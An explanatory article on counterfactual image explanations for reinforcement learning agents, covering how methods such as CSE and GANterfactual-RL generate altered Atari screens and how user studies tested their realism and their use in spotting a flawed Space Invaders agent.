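# User studies of explanations for agent behaviour: whether generated images look real and whether explanations help people find a flawed agent

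## What these studies ask, and the terms they use

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of learned agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action. In reinforcement learning, it learns which actions to choose by trial and error, guided by rewards. What it learns is usually stored in a large neural network, and people can learn little from the network's numbers about why the agent chose a particular action. Some methods therefore generate a counterfactual explanation, which here means a picture of the situation, altered so that the agent would have acted differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and notes that the field has produced comparatively few explanations of this kind. A small number of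 experiments have tested with volunteers whether such pictures are useful to people.

The most important experiments here come from Olson, Khanna and colleagues at Oregon State University, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). They had acceptance testing in mind, the check that a customer makes before putting a finished product into use. In their scenario, someone who is not an expert in machine learning watches a replay of an agent that is about to go into service. She stops at key moments and asks what would have had to look different for the agent to do something else. She then has to judge from the answers whether the agent has picked up on the relevant parts of the scene.

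She cannot go by the score alone, because an agent can score well for bad reasons. In the Atari game Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle according to where the ball is, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents learn to use this guide. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that thoroughly beats this opponent in the ordinary game but cannot return the ball once the opponent is hidden. Nobody would suspect this from watching ordinary play. Importance maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect a decision, do not reveal the problem either. According to Blüml and colleagues, they highlight the ball and both paddles,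 which suggests that the agent attends to everything it should.

Olson and colleagues built the same difficulty into their experiment. They prepared a sound agent and a flawed one with almost equal average scores, and chose a flaw they judged too subtle to spot just by watching the agent play.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Their test game was Space Invaders, which a newcomer can learn in minutes. The player slides a laser cannon (the "ship") along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind three barriers and shoots at rows of approaching aliens. The game ends when the player loses their last life to enemy fire or the aliens reach Earth, according to the Farama Foundation's *SpaceInvaders* page, which documents the research version of the game.

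A *state* is the situation the agent faces at one moment, here the image on the screen. Olson and colleagues' agent receives the latest four images together, shrunk and without colour, because a single image does not show which way a bullet is travelling. An *action* is a move the agent can make. Space Invaders has six: do nothing, shoot, move left, move right, move left while shooting, and move right while shooting. The *reward* is the number the agent learns to collect, here points. According to the Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders* page on the two-player version, an ordinary alien is worth between 5 and 30 points, depending on how high up it starts.

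The *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each state. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. For a given screen, a policy might assign 0.7 to "move left and shoot", 0.2 to "move left" and split the rest among the other four actions. Training adjusts these probabilities to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. It does not specify which objects on the screen the agent should use. If an agent playing Pong can score as many points by tracking the opponent's paddle as by tracking the ball, the reward does not favour the ball.

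If an agent performs action *a* in state *s*, a *counterfactual state* *s′* is a minimally changed version of *s* in which the agent's policy chooses a different action, *a′*. The real image *s* is the *query state*, and *a′* is the *counterfactual action*. In Olson and colleagues' opening example, the query state is a Space Invaders screen on which the agent moves left and shoots. The counterfactual state is nearly the same screen with one alien gone, and there the agent moves right. A viewer who compares the two can answer the question "why did it not go right?" by pointing to the alien that is missing from the second screen.

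The word "minimally" matters because a viewer could not tell which of several changes made the agent act differently. A second picture might, for example, remove six aliens, repair a barrier and move the ship. Even a small change can be hard to find on a crowded screen, so Olson and colleagues added *highlights*, a coloured overlay that marks where the two images differ. Their definition also limits the explanation to what in the present image tips a single decision, and leaves out the agent's longer-term plan.

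Researchers can obtain a counterfactual state in two ways. One is to create it with a generative model, a neural network that produces new images. Olson and colleagues call their version counterfactual state explanations (CSE). The other is to search a large store of recorded play for a real image that is close to the query state in the agent's internal representation, but in which the agent acted differently. This is called a *nearest-neighbour counterfactual*, and Olson and colleagues compared CSE with it in their experiment.

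### Looking real, changing the action, helping a person

Three properties of such pictures are easy to confuse. *Visual fidelity* is how much an image looks to people as if the game itself had produced it. *Validity* is how often the agent takes the intended action when it is given the altered images. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, compute it as the share of tested images that succeed. *Usefulness* is whether the picture helps someone do something, so it depends on the person. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, observe that developers want to know why an agent fails, end users whether they can trust it, and regulators who is accountable. In the acceptance test, the person shopping for an agent is an end user.

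Papers don't use these terms consistently. Olson and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely an image resembles the game, whereas Rachum and colleagues use both "fidelity" and "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches the model it explains. An image can resemble the game closely but match the model poorly, or the reverse.

Visual fidelity alone is easy to achieve. An exact copy of the query state looks perfectly real, but it doesn't change the agent's action, so the viewer learns nothing from it. Olson and colleagues got such copies under some settings when they tried the Contrastive Explanation Method, an existing technique that looks for absent features that would make the agent choose a different action.

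Under other settings the method filled the screen with specks that the researchers call "snow". Such pictures show what validity on its own would look like. If a screenful of specks does switch the agent from left to right, it counts as a success by the formula, yet it looks nothing like Space Invaders and points to no object that a viewer could name. (Olson and colleagues do not report how often the snowy images switched the action. They judged them too poor to show to participants at all.)

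Explanations can be useful without being valid, as the CSE images show. Huber and colleagues fed CSE images for Space Invaders back to the two agents that Olson's group had trained. The sound agent chose the intended action in only 18% of cases, and the flawed agent in 17%. With six actions to choose from, that is about the rate expected by chance. Yet the share of participants who picked out the flawed agent had risen from 57% to 90% after they saw CSE images, which human raters found only moderately realistic.

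That low figure may partly reflect how the images were tested. Huber and colleagues used different images from the ones participants had seen, and because the generator draws only one image at a time, they had to show the agent the same still image four times instead of four successive moments. But their own method reached 70% and 53% under the same procedure, so the procedure cannot account for the whole shortfall. They explain participants' success by saying that finding this particular flaw did not require valid images. The flawed agent could not see one object on the screen, and CSE images tend to leave an object unchanged if it plays no part in the agent's choices. A viewer who notices that everything except that object changes from picture to picture can find the flaw, whether or not the agent would really have moved right. This explanation seems plausible, but it limits what the success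 proves, because finding a different kind of flaw might well require pictures that really do change the agent's action.

A counterfactual image also needs to be close to the query state, even if it looks real and the agent acts differently in it. A nearest-neighbour counterfactual is a real game image from a moment when the agent took a different action. But even 25 million recorded images did not always include one close to the query state, and participants who saw these images were often confused by how much had changed.

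### Why the agent's own probabilities will not do

Olson and colleagues reject scoring a counterfactual state by π(a′|s′), the probability that the agent gives to the counterfactual action when it receives the altered image. This would be faster than running experiments with people, because the policy already assigns a probability to every action, but they consider the measure misleading for two reasons.

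The probability can be high for an image that anyone would immediately recognise as fake. A policy network turns any grid of pixels into probabilities that add up to one. It has no separate output for "this is not a game screen", so a screen of static still gets six probabilities, one of which may be close to 1. The probability can also be high for an adversarial example, an image with changes too faint to see but arranged to switch the network's output. The image looks real and the agent responds as intended, but a person comparing it with the query state would see no difference.

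Maximising validity directly does not help. Olson and colleagues built a stripped-down generator for comparison that did little more than raise the probability of the counterfactual action, and participants found its images mostly fake. Adding more computed scores would not solve the problem either. Huber and colleagues also measure proximity, which is higher when the total change in pixel values is smaller, but an adversarial example would score very well on both validity and proximity while explaining nothing.

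The complaint also applies outside games. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) argue that most computed measures of explanation quality rarely reflect usefulness to end users. One common measure gives higher scores to explanations that change fewer features, but explanations tuned to it often suggest nothing a person could act on. They concede that tests with human participants, which researchers generally regard as the gold standard, are expensive and hard to reproduce.

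### Comparing people with and without explanations

To test whether an explanation helps, experimenters usually include a *control condition*, in which participants do the same task without the explanation. In this *no-explanation condition*, participants see how the agent behaves but get no counterfactual states. Without this comparison, a high score might only show that the task was easy.

In a *between-subjects* comparison, different people take part in each condition. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) recruited 70 people online and randomly assigned 33 to a control group and 37 to a group that received explanations. This design prevents a person's answers in one condition from affecting their answers in another. However, the groups may differ from the start, particularly when they are small. In the Pac-Man experiment of Huber and colleagues, women made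 up 40% of the control group and 26% of one of the explanation groups, and average attitudes to AI also differed.

A *within-subjects* comparison puts the same people through both conditions and compares each person's results with their own. This removes differences between groups, but people may do better the second time through practice alone. Olson and colleagues combined within-subjects and between-subjects comparisons. Each of their 60 participants judged the agents first without explanations and then with them (within subjects). For the explanations, 30 participants saw CSE images and the other 30 saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals (between subjects).

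The *chance level* is how often a person would be right by guessing. Someone who picks one of two agents at random is right half the time. If the person must also name which of four objects the flawed agent cannot see, the chance of guessing both correctly is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, or 12.5%. Olson and colleagues use this figure for the harder task. The calculation assumes that the guesser always names an agent. Participants could also answer "can't tell", and someone who included that answer in their random guesses would be right less often.

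Olson and colleagues asked three questions. The first was whether deep generative models can produce counterfactual states that look as if the Atari game had made them. The second was whether such states can show people with no expertise in machine learning enough about how an agent chooses its actions for them to pick out a flawed one. The third was whether they can do so more effectively than nearest-neighbour counterfactuals. The first question is about visual fidelity and the other two are about usefulness. None is about validity, so the experiment could succeed without revealing the weakness that Huber's group measured two years later.

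*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper, came first. Its 30 participants rated how real the images looked and how well they understood the agent, but they were not given a flawed agent to find. The realism ratings are identical to those in the 2021 paper, so the two papers very probably report the same realism experiment.

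The ratings of understanding show why the later study needed a flawed agent. After seeing the counterfactual states, 15 of the 30 people rated their understanding higher than before, 8 rated it lower and 7 did not change their rating. The p-value was 0.098, so an improvement at least this strong would turn up about one time in ten if the pictures made no difference. Even a clearer result would have shown only that people felt better informed. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 participants tried to work out what goal a Pac-Man agent was pursuing, and the explanations led people to overestimate how well they could do it. When experimenters put a defect in the agent themselves, they can check whether each participant's answer is right.

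## How the counterfactual images are made

A generator of counterfactual states has to change the parts of the image that lead the agent to its present action and leave the rest alone, without being given those parts in advance. CSE, the method of Olson and colleagues, separates the information in a screen into a description of the scene that doesn't reveal what the agent will do and a representation of only what the agent will do. The generator then redraws the screen from the same scene description and a different action.

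The method starts with an agent that someone else has already trained. Olson and colleagues split its policy network in two near the end. The earlier part, *A*, turns the screen *s* into a list of 256 numbers, *z* = *A*(*s*), which is the agent's internal representation of the scene. The later part, π, turns *z* into the action distribution π(*z*), which for Space Invaders gives a probability for each of six actions. To collect training data, the researchers let the agent play for 25 million steps and recorded each screen with its action distribution. The agent moved at random about one time in five to add variety.

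### Separating the scene from the action

Two networks draw the pictures. An encoder *E* compresses the colour screen into a code of only 16 numbers, and a generator *G* draws a full screen from that code and the action distribution. Training pushes down a quantity called a loss, which here is the average squared difference between the redrawn screen and the original:

L_AE = mean of ‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖²

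This loss alone does not give a usable generator. The code can hold everything *G* needs to redraw the screen, so *G* learns to ignore the action distribution, and changing the distribution later changes nothing in the picture. Olson and colleagues ran into exactly this. They took their remedy from Fader Networks, an earlier method that can redraw a flower in another colour while keeping its shape. A further network, the discriminator *D*, learns to guess the action distribution from the code:

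L_D = mean of ‖D(E(s)) − π(A(s))‖²

The encoder is trained against it, to make the guess as uninformative as possible:

L_Adv = λ × mean of −H(D(E(s)))

*H* is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. With six actions, it is highest when *D* gives each a probability of 1/6, meaning that *D* cannot predict the agent's action from the code. *G* then has to get information about the action from the action distribution.

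Suppose an agent shoots whenever an alien is directly above its ship. The alien's presence there predicts the action, so the encoder has to leave it out of the code, and *G* has to reconstruct it from a high probability of shooting. If someone lowers that probability, *G* should draw the screen without the alien. The same reasoning suggests why CSE images tend not to change objects that the agent cannot see. The flawed agent could not see its own ship, so the ship's position should predict little about the agent's actions and can stay in the code. *G* then draws the ship in the same place whatever action probabilities it receives. In the CSE images for that agent, the ship never moved.

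The weight λ sets how strongly training removes action information from the code. If λ is low, enough action information remains for *G* to rely on the code, and the counterfactual state is almost indistinguishable from the query state. If λ is very high, the code loses too much information to produce a coherent image. Olson and colleagues chose 50 for most agents by looking at the results. They used 100 for the flawed agent to make the changes easy to see, so the two agents' images in their experiment came from generators trained with different values of λ. They thought a non-expert could find a good value by eye, since a fairly wide range works, but they had no automatic way of choosing one.

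Most of a Space Invaders screen is background, and many tiny background errors can together outweigh the error from a missing bullet a few pixels in size. Olson and colleagues therefore *clip* the loss, replacing it with max(loss, C), where C = 0.0001. The loss is constant below C, so in practice training ignores any pixel value within 2 of the correct one on the scale from 0 to 255, and larger errors, such as a missing bullet, count for more.

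### Finding a plausible action distribution

Olson and colleagues needed a distribution that the agent might produce on a similar screen. Setting the probability of "move right" to 1 and the others to 0 would be simple, but an agent may never produce such a distribution, and *G* generates poor images from inputs unlike those in its training.

Gradient descent could adjust the numbers in *z* little by little to make the counterfactual action more likely, but it might end in a "hole", a combination of numbers that corresponds to no real screen. The researchers therefore trained a Wasserstein auto-encoder, a pair of networks that compresses *z* into 128 numbers, *z*_w, and expands it again. Its loss combines the error in restoring *z* with a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, that keeps the overall distribution of compressed points close to a chosen one. This leaves fewer holes, and screens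 that the agent represents similarly tend to stay close together. When the researchers let the agent play from the compressed and restored representation, its average score did not drop.

The search then looks for the point *z*_w* that minimises

‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

where *E*_w and *D*_w are the compressing and expanding networks and *a′* is the counterfactual action. The squared distance keeps the point near the query state. The logarithm rewards a high probability of *a′*: it is about −0.2 when that probability is 0.2, −2.3 at 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.99. Olson and colleagues began with a stricter version, which required *a′* to be the agent's most likely action and minimised only the distance. The formula above relaxes the requirement into a trade-off, because that is easier to optimise.

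Once the search ends, *D*_w expands the point, π converts the result into six probabilities, and *G* draws the counterfactual state from these and the original code *E*(*s*). The search therefore affects the picture only through six numbers. It also makes *a′* likely only for an internal representation, and no step feeds the finished picture to the agent to check that it produces that representation. Huber and colleagues give this as one reason why CSE images so seldom change the agent's action. The other reason they give is that much of the training goes into making the code independent of the action.

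Olson and colleagues also tested the method without some of these parts. When *G* received only the action distribution, its images were extremely poor. With the Wasserstein auto-encoder but no encoder or discriminator, they were still quite unrealistic. In another test, the researchers left out the Wasserstein auto-encoder and set the probability of *a′* slightly above that of the original action. The images were as good as those made with the auto-encoder and showed a small but meaningful change. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that every component is necessary for high-quality images. The stronger argument for the auto-encoder is that the agent might never produce a distribution adjusted by hand.

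### Highlights and artefacts

To make the highlights, Olson and colleagues take the absolute difference between the original screen and the counterfactual state, blur it and lay it over the query state in a single colour, blue for Space Invaders. Because the calculation uses the original screen, the highlights mark *G*'s drawing errors as well as the changes that come from the new action, and a viewer cannot tell them apart. Comparing the counterfactual state with *G*'s redrawing of the query state would have cancelled the errors common to both.

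Most of the artefacts were minor, such as blur. More noticeably, shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappeared despite the clipping. Olson and colleagues point out that losing small objects could matter more in a game like Pong, where the ball is small.

The oddest example is a counterfactual state from Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. It shows two submarines, although no training image did. The code probably implied one position and the new action distribution another, and drawing both gave a lower squared error than choosing the wrong one. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a building, the images can be clear but the highlights hard to read. The climber stays at a fixed height on the screen while the whole tower moves down, so a small step changes pixels everywhere.

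### Using real images, or adding pixels

The nearest-neighbour method avoids drawing errors because it retrieves existing screens rather than generating new ones. Olson and colleagues stored 25 million screens, each with its representation *z* and the action the agent took, and compared representations by straight-line (L2) distance.

Two screens with similar representations can still look quite different. Some of the retrieved images had an extra alien on the far side of the screen from the ship, and others came from after the game had reset. The problem was worse with the flawed agent, because the retrieved images often showed its ship in a new position, which would suggest to a viewer that the agent was paying attention to the ship. Such changes are to be expected if the agent cannot see the ship, because the ship's position then has little effect on *z* and the search does not favour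 images that match it.

The two methods also chose the counterfactual action differently. For the nearest-neighbour images, Olson and colleagues took the alternative action with the closest match. For CSE, they excluded "do nothing" and took the action that required the *largest* move in the compressed space, because the closest alternative often produced no visible change. The change in each CSE image is therefore minimal for the action shown, but that action is the one furthest from the agent's actual choice.

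The Contrastive Explanation Method, which was left out of the experiment because of the "snow" in its images, works directly on pixels. It has no generator trained to produce realistic aliens and barriers, and an Atari screen has so many pixels that even an extensive search over the method's settings did not produce usable images.

### Translating from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, treats the task as image translation, the technique that turns photographs of horses into photographs of zebras while keeping the background. Each action defines an image domain:

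A_i = {s ∈ S | π(s) = a_i}

Each action *a*_i has a domain, the set of all screens on which the agent chooses that action. To explain why the agent did not move right, the method translates the query state from its current domain into the "move right" domain.

There are six domains in Space Invaders, so Huber and colleagues used StarGAN, a network built for translation between several domains. Its generator takes the screen and the desired action and produces a new screen, G(s, a′). A discriminator judges whether a screen is real or generated and which action the agent would take on it. Three losses guide the generator. The adversarial loss rewards pictures that the discriminator takes for real, and the classification loss, −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′)), rewards those that it assigns to the desired action. The reconstruction loss is

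L_rec = mean of ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

The generator also translates the generated picture back to the original action, and a reconstruction loss penalises any difference between the result and the query state. If the generator moved an irrelevant barrier in the first translation, it would have to put it back exactly in the second, so leaving the barrier alone is easier. This loss has ten times the weight of the classification loss.

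GANterfactual-RL needs only screens and the actions the agent chose on them, whereas CSE needs access to the agent's network. GANterfactual-RL also trains its image generator to produce pictures that match the desired action. But a discriminator that has learned to imitate the agent checks this match, and the agent itself is not used during training, so a picture can pass the check without changing the agent's action.

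Huber and colleagues also cleaned the training data by dropping screens on which the agent had made a random move, removing duplicates and evening out the number of screens per action. For a Pac-Man agent trained on the ordinary rewards, skipping these steps reduced validity from 0.59 to 0.45. In the Space Invaders data, they kept the duplicates and the unequal numbers of screens per action to stay closer to the conditions of Olson and colleagues.

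### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Three of the measures that Huber and colleagues use can be written as follows, where *s′* is the generated image, *N* the number of images tested, *N*_T the number on which the agent takes the intended action, and *S* the number of colour values in an image (3 × width × height):

Validity = N_T / N

Proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 × S)

Sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S

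The expression ‖s − s′‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes, and ‖s − s′‖₀ counts how many values changed. Higher scores are better for validity, proximity and sparsity. If a generator shifts every value by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, proximity is 0.996 but sparsity is 0. An exact copy of the query state scores 1 on both, so neither score is very informative without validity.

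Huber and colleagues obtained the following averages for the normal and the flawed Space Invaders agent.

| Agent | Method | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | GANterfactual-RL | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.011 |
| Normal | CSE | 0.18 | 0.995 | 0.89 | 6.180 |
| Flawed | GANterfactual-RL | 0.53 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.011 |
| Flawed | CSE | 0.17 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.020 |

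The methods score almost the same on proximity, because so little of the screen changes in any of the pictures, but they differ clearly in validity. The difference in validity was also clear for three Pac-Man agents with five actions to choose from, where GANterfactual-RL reached between 0.46 and 0.59 and CSE between 0.20 and 0.28. A careless reimplementation is unlikely to have handicapped CSE, because Huber and colleagues retrained it with the published code and settings, and Matthew Olson, who led the original work, co-wrote the comparison.

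For Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues selected 500 test screens for each of the six actions and removed any copies of them from the training set. They stacked each generated image four times, then converted it to grey and shrank it as the agent requires. Such a stack shows no motion, so even a real, unaltered screen might lead the agent to a different action. They do not report how often that happens, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall from 1.0 is due to the stacking.

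Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) argue in *SAFE-RL* that using a single image may also have harmed the training of GANterfactual-RL. The agent chose each action based on four images, but the training set kept only the latest image, labelled with that action. Two nearly identical images can therefore have different labels because a bullet was rising in one and falling in the other, and the discriminator cannot learn the difference.

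An independent test also found that GANterfactual-RL often misses its target. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, tried it on two small grid worlds, games played on a board of squares, and measured validity of 0.58 and 0.46. When they gave the agents only a tenth of the training, validity barely changed in one game (0.55) but fell to 0.20 in the other. In the game where it barely changed, the share of generated states that obeyed the rules dropped from 76% to 47%. Gajcin and Dusparic had expected such problems, because a half-trained agent acts partly at random, which makes the domains for different actions hard to separate. They suggest that the method may also have done worse because it was designed for images, which their games did not use. Still, the result is a concern for acceptance testing, where a buyer would want to catch a poorly trained agent.

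RACCER tries out sequences of moves from the query state until it reaches a real state in which the agent takes the desired action, so any state it returns is guaranteed to be valid. In one game, it found no such state in 123 cases, about a quarter of the total. In 80 of those, a well-trained agent would never have taken the desired action, but GANterfactual-RL produces an image even in such cases.

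### Newer generators

Samadi and colleagues changed the generator to draw all four grey images, plus a colour version of the latest one for people to look at. They also used the agent in training, through the loss −log π(a′|s′). Olson and colleagues rejected that probability as a measure of quality because an imperceptible change can raise it. SAFE-RL partly guards against this with a discriminator that penalises unrealistic pictures and another loss that penalises changes outside the regions an importance map marks as influential. Samadi and colleagues report better validity, proximity and sparsity than CSE or GANterfactual-RL.

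*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) also uses importance maps to make counterfactual states, but more directly, by removing the marked regions from the screen. In one Seaquest example, removing a shark changes the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and right. This method is easy to understand, but deletion alone cannot show whether the agent would have acted differently if an enemy had appeared.

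In 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* used a different kind of generator, based on a world model. A world model is a network that predicts how a game will continue after a given action, and some agents, such as DreamerV3, learn one in order to practise inside it. The paper builds on DreamerV3 and adds a second model that runs backwards. The user names the action they expected. The forward model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model generates the state that should have come before it. The researchers trained the reverse model on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order, so it learns which situations usually precede a given action and outcome. This is close to learning when the agent would choose that action, but not identical. The reverse model's loss measures how well it reconstructs past images and has no term for whether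 the agent would act as intended in the generated state.

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, have become a major way to make counterfactual images for image classifiers, according to *FiRe* (2026). One such method, DiME, uses the classifier's responses to steer the noise removal towards the desired class. The images are realistic but take a lot of computation to produce. *Look Back* (2026) adapted a diffusion world model of Chrome's dinosaur game to predict what would have happened after a different action. Its purpose was to train better policies, so its images show the consequences of another action but do not explain why the agent did not choose it.

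Progress on explaining agents has been slower. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says that counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far been limited to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. However, Samadi and colleagues had also applied their method to simulated motorway driving and roundabouts.

Researchers who can edit the game itself may not need a generator. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one item in the game's description of the scene, such as whether the player holds an iron pickaxe, and had the game draw the result. Pictures made this way have no blur or missing objects, and exactly one thing differs from the original scene. The researchers used them to study the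 agent's estimate of future reward in each state, and did not show them to volunteers as explanations. They had to decide in advance which item to change, whereas CSE and GANterfactual-RL start from a desired action and search for the change that would make the agent choose it.

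## Testing whether the images look real

The first of the two Space Invaders studies tested only whether the images looked real. Olson and colleagues brought 30 people who were not machine learning experts into their laboratory. Twenty were men and ten were women, about half were undergraduates, and four in five were between 18 and 30. The participants played Space Invaders for five minutes to learn what the game looks like, then rated how real 30 still images looked. Ten images came from the game, ten from CSE and ten from an *ablated* model, a version of the generator with some parts removed. Each participant saw the images in a different random order.

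The rating scale had six points, from 1 for "Completely Fake" to 6 for "Completely real".

| Source of the images | Average rating | Label of the nearest point |
|---|---|---|
| The game itself | 4.97 | Most parts real |
| CSE | 4.00 | More than half real |
| Ablated model | 1.93 | Most parts fake |

Participants gave the game's own screens only 4.97, perhaps because people who know that some pictures are fake become suspicious of all of them. Even a perfect generator could therefore be expected to score only about 4.97. The CSE images scored 0.97 points below the real ones, but without that comparison they would seem to have fallen two points short of looking real.

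Participants gave the ablated model's images low ratings, which rules out the possibility that CSE got its score only because they could not recognise a fake or were not looking carefully. CSE scored 2.07 points higher than the ablated model, about 68% of the 3.04-point gap between the ablated model and the real game.

Comparing CSE with the ablated model also tests whether CSE's design matters. Olson and colleagues removed the encoder, the discriminator and the Wasserstein auto-encoder, which left a generator that redraws the screen from the agent's internal representation *z*. To make a counterfactual image, they adjusted *z* directly until the agent was likely to take the counterfactual action. The full method was rated much higher, but because all three parts were removed together, the ratings can't be used to tell which of them made the difference.

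The ratings also miss some errors. If the generator leaves out a bullet, the image may still look like a normal screen, and a viewer would need to compare it with the query state to notice the omission. Disappearing shots were among the more noticeable faults of CSE in Space Invaders, but they may not have lowered its ratings in this study.

It is also unclear which version of CSE the participants rated. Olson and colleagues' 2019 workshop paper gives the same three averages but describes a somewhat different generator, with a weight λ of 20 instead of 50 and training data from 40 million steps of play instead of 25 million. It also does not mention clipping the loss. If both papers report one experiment, participants probably rated images from the earlier version. Neither paper reports realism ratings for the flawed agent's images. The generator for those images used a higher λ, which can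 make images less realistic, so the rating of 4.00 may not apply to half of the CSE images in the second study.

### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Olson and colleagues compared the ratings for CSE and real images with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between paired scores by size, ignoring which score was higher, and then compares the total ranks of the differences in each direction. The one-sided p-value was 0.458, which means that if CSE and real images looked equally real, a result at least this favourable to the real images would occur nearly half the time.

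Olson and colleagues cautiously concluded that the CSE images looked close to the game on average, but were not perfect. Their test does not show that people could not tell the generated images from real ones. A study with only three participants, for example, would rarely find a significant difference, however bad the images were.

*Equivalence testing* is a way to show that two things are nearly the same. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large, using a one-sided test in each direction. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. For realism, only one direction matters, because it would not be a problem if the generated images looked more real than the game.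 Statisticians call the one-directional version a non-inferiority test.

The researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. Afterwards, they could always choose one just wide enough for their result to pass. Olson and colleagues set no margin, but it is possible to work out how their result would have fared. With a margin of half a point, it would have failed, because the observed gap of 0.97 is already larger. A margin of one full point, the distance between neighbouring labels, would hardly have helped. With 30 participants, each contributing one difference, the upper end of the confidence interval is

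0.97 + 1.70 × SD / √30

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from person to person. The result stays below 1 only if the SD is less than about 0.1, and people's ratings would never agree that closely. The study therefore provides no evidence that CSE images look as real as the game. The averages suggest that they look somewhat less real.

### What the test may have compared

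The p-value is surprisingly high for a gap of almost one point. Olson and colleagues do not report standard deviations or say what counted as one pair in the test. Each participant probably contributed one pair, made up of their average rating for the ten real images and their average rating for the ten CSE images.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this is puzzling. In a paired t-test, the most common test for such data, the test statistic is

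t = average difference / (SD / √n)

With 30 pairs, a difference is non-significant at the two-sided 5% level if *t* is below 2.045. For an average difference of 0.97, the SD of the differences must then be at least 0.97 × √30 / 2.045, or about 2.6 points (about 3.1 for a one-sided test). Participants would have had to disagree so widely that it would be ordinary for one person to rate the CSE images 1.6 points above the real ones and for another to rate them 3.6 points below. Averages over ten images usually vary less than that. A one-sided p-value of 0.458 would be impossible in this t-test, since even the greatest spread possible on a six-point scale would give about 0.15.

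The Wilcoxon test can produce such a value because it depends mostly on the order of the differences rather than their size. Suppose that 21 participants rated the CSE images 0.1 points higher than the real ones and the other nine rated them 3.5 points lower. The average gap would be 0.98 points. The 21 small differences would take ranks 1 to 21, which add up to 231, and the nine large ones would take ranks 22 to 30, which add up to 234. Because these totals are almost equal, the test would show no significant difference. In that case, most people could not tell the images apart while a minority spotted the fakes easily, which is different from everyone finding the CSE images slightly less real.

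Another possibility is that the test compared images instead of people. If Olson and colleagues averaged all participants' ratings for each image, they would have had ten pairs, and an SD of about 1.4 would have been enough to make the t-test non-significant. The pattern just described could then arise if three of the ten CSE images were bad and seven were good. However, it is unclear how they would have paired each real image with a CSE image, and a test on ten images would be a poor guide to whether 30 people saw a difference. The standard deviations would help to settle the matter, and the individual ratings would settle it completely.

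### Real-or-fake judgements

A rating scale has no chance level, and two people may give different scores to images they find equally realistic. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) lists two common alternatives, asking which of two videos people prefer and asking whether a video is real or fake, and uses the second in its own experiment. Participants watch each video twice before they answer, while a camera tracks their eyes, because the answer alone reveals little about what they noticed.

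*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) turned the real-or-fake question into a standard test for image generators. Online workers judge 50 real and 50 generated images with no time limit, knowing that the split is even. The score is the share of images they get wrong. Because half of the images are real, a score of 50% means the workers did no better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues recommend 30 workers per generator, because the results became fairly stable at about that number. To qualify, workers must first correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and at least 65% of the fake ones in a separate round, which someone who guesses would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

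In the test of StyleGAN, one of the best generators of the time, workers misjudged 50.7% of small pictures of faces, about the rate expected from guessing. They tended to answer "real" for both real and fake faces, so they misjudged 62.2% of the fakes but only 39.3% of the real ones.

*d-prime* (d′), a measure from the psychology of perception, separates this inclination from the ability to tell images apart. It assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of realness, that these impressions vary from image to image, and that real images give a stronger impression on average. d′ is the distance between the averages for real and fake images, measured in standard deviations. For real-or-fake judgements it is

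d′ = z(share of real images called real) − z(share of fakes called real)

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the StyleGAN test, workers judged 60.7% of the real faces and 62.2% of the fakes to be real. This gives a d′ of about −0.04, so on average they could not tell the two apart. On larger and sharper pictures of faces, workers misjudged only 27.6% of the images, counting both StyleGAN's and the real ones mixed in with them. Generated images may therefore pass as real more easily in a game with coarse graphics than elsewhere.

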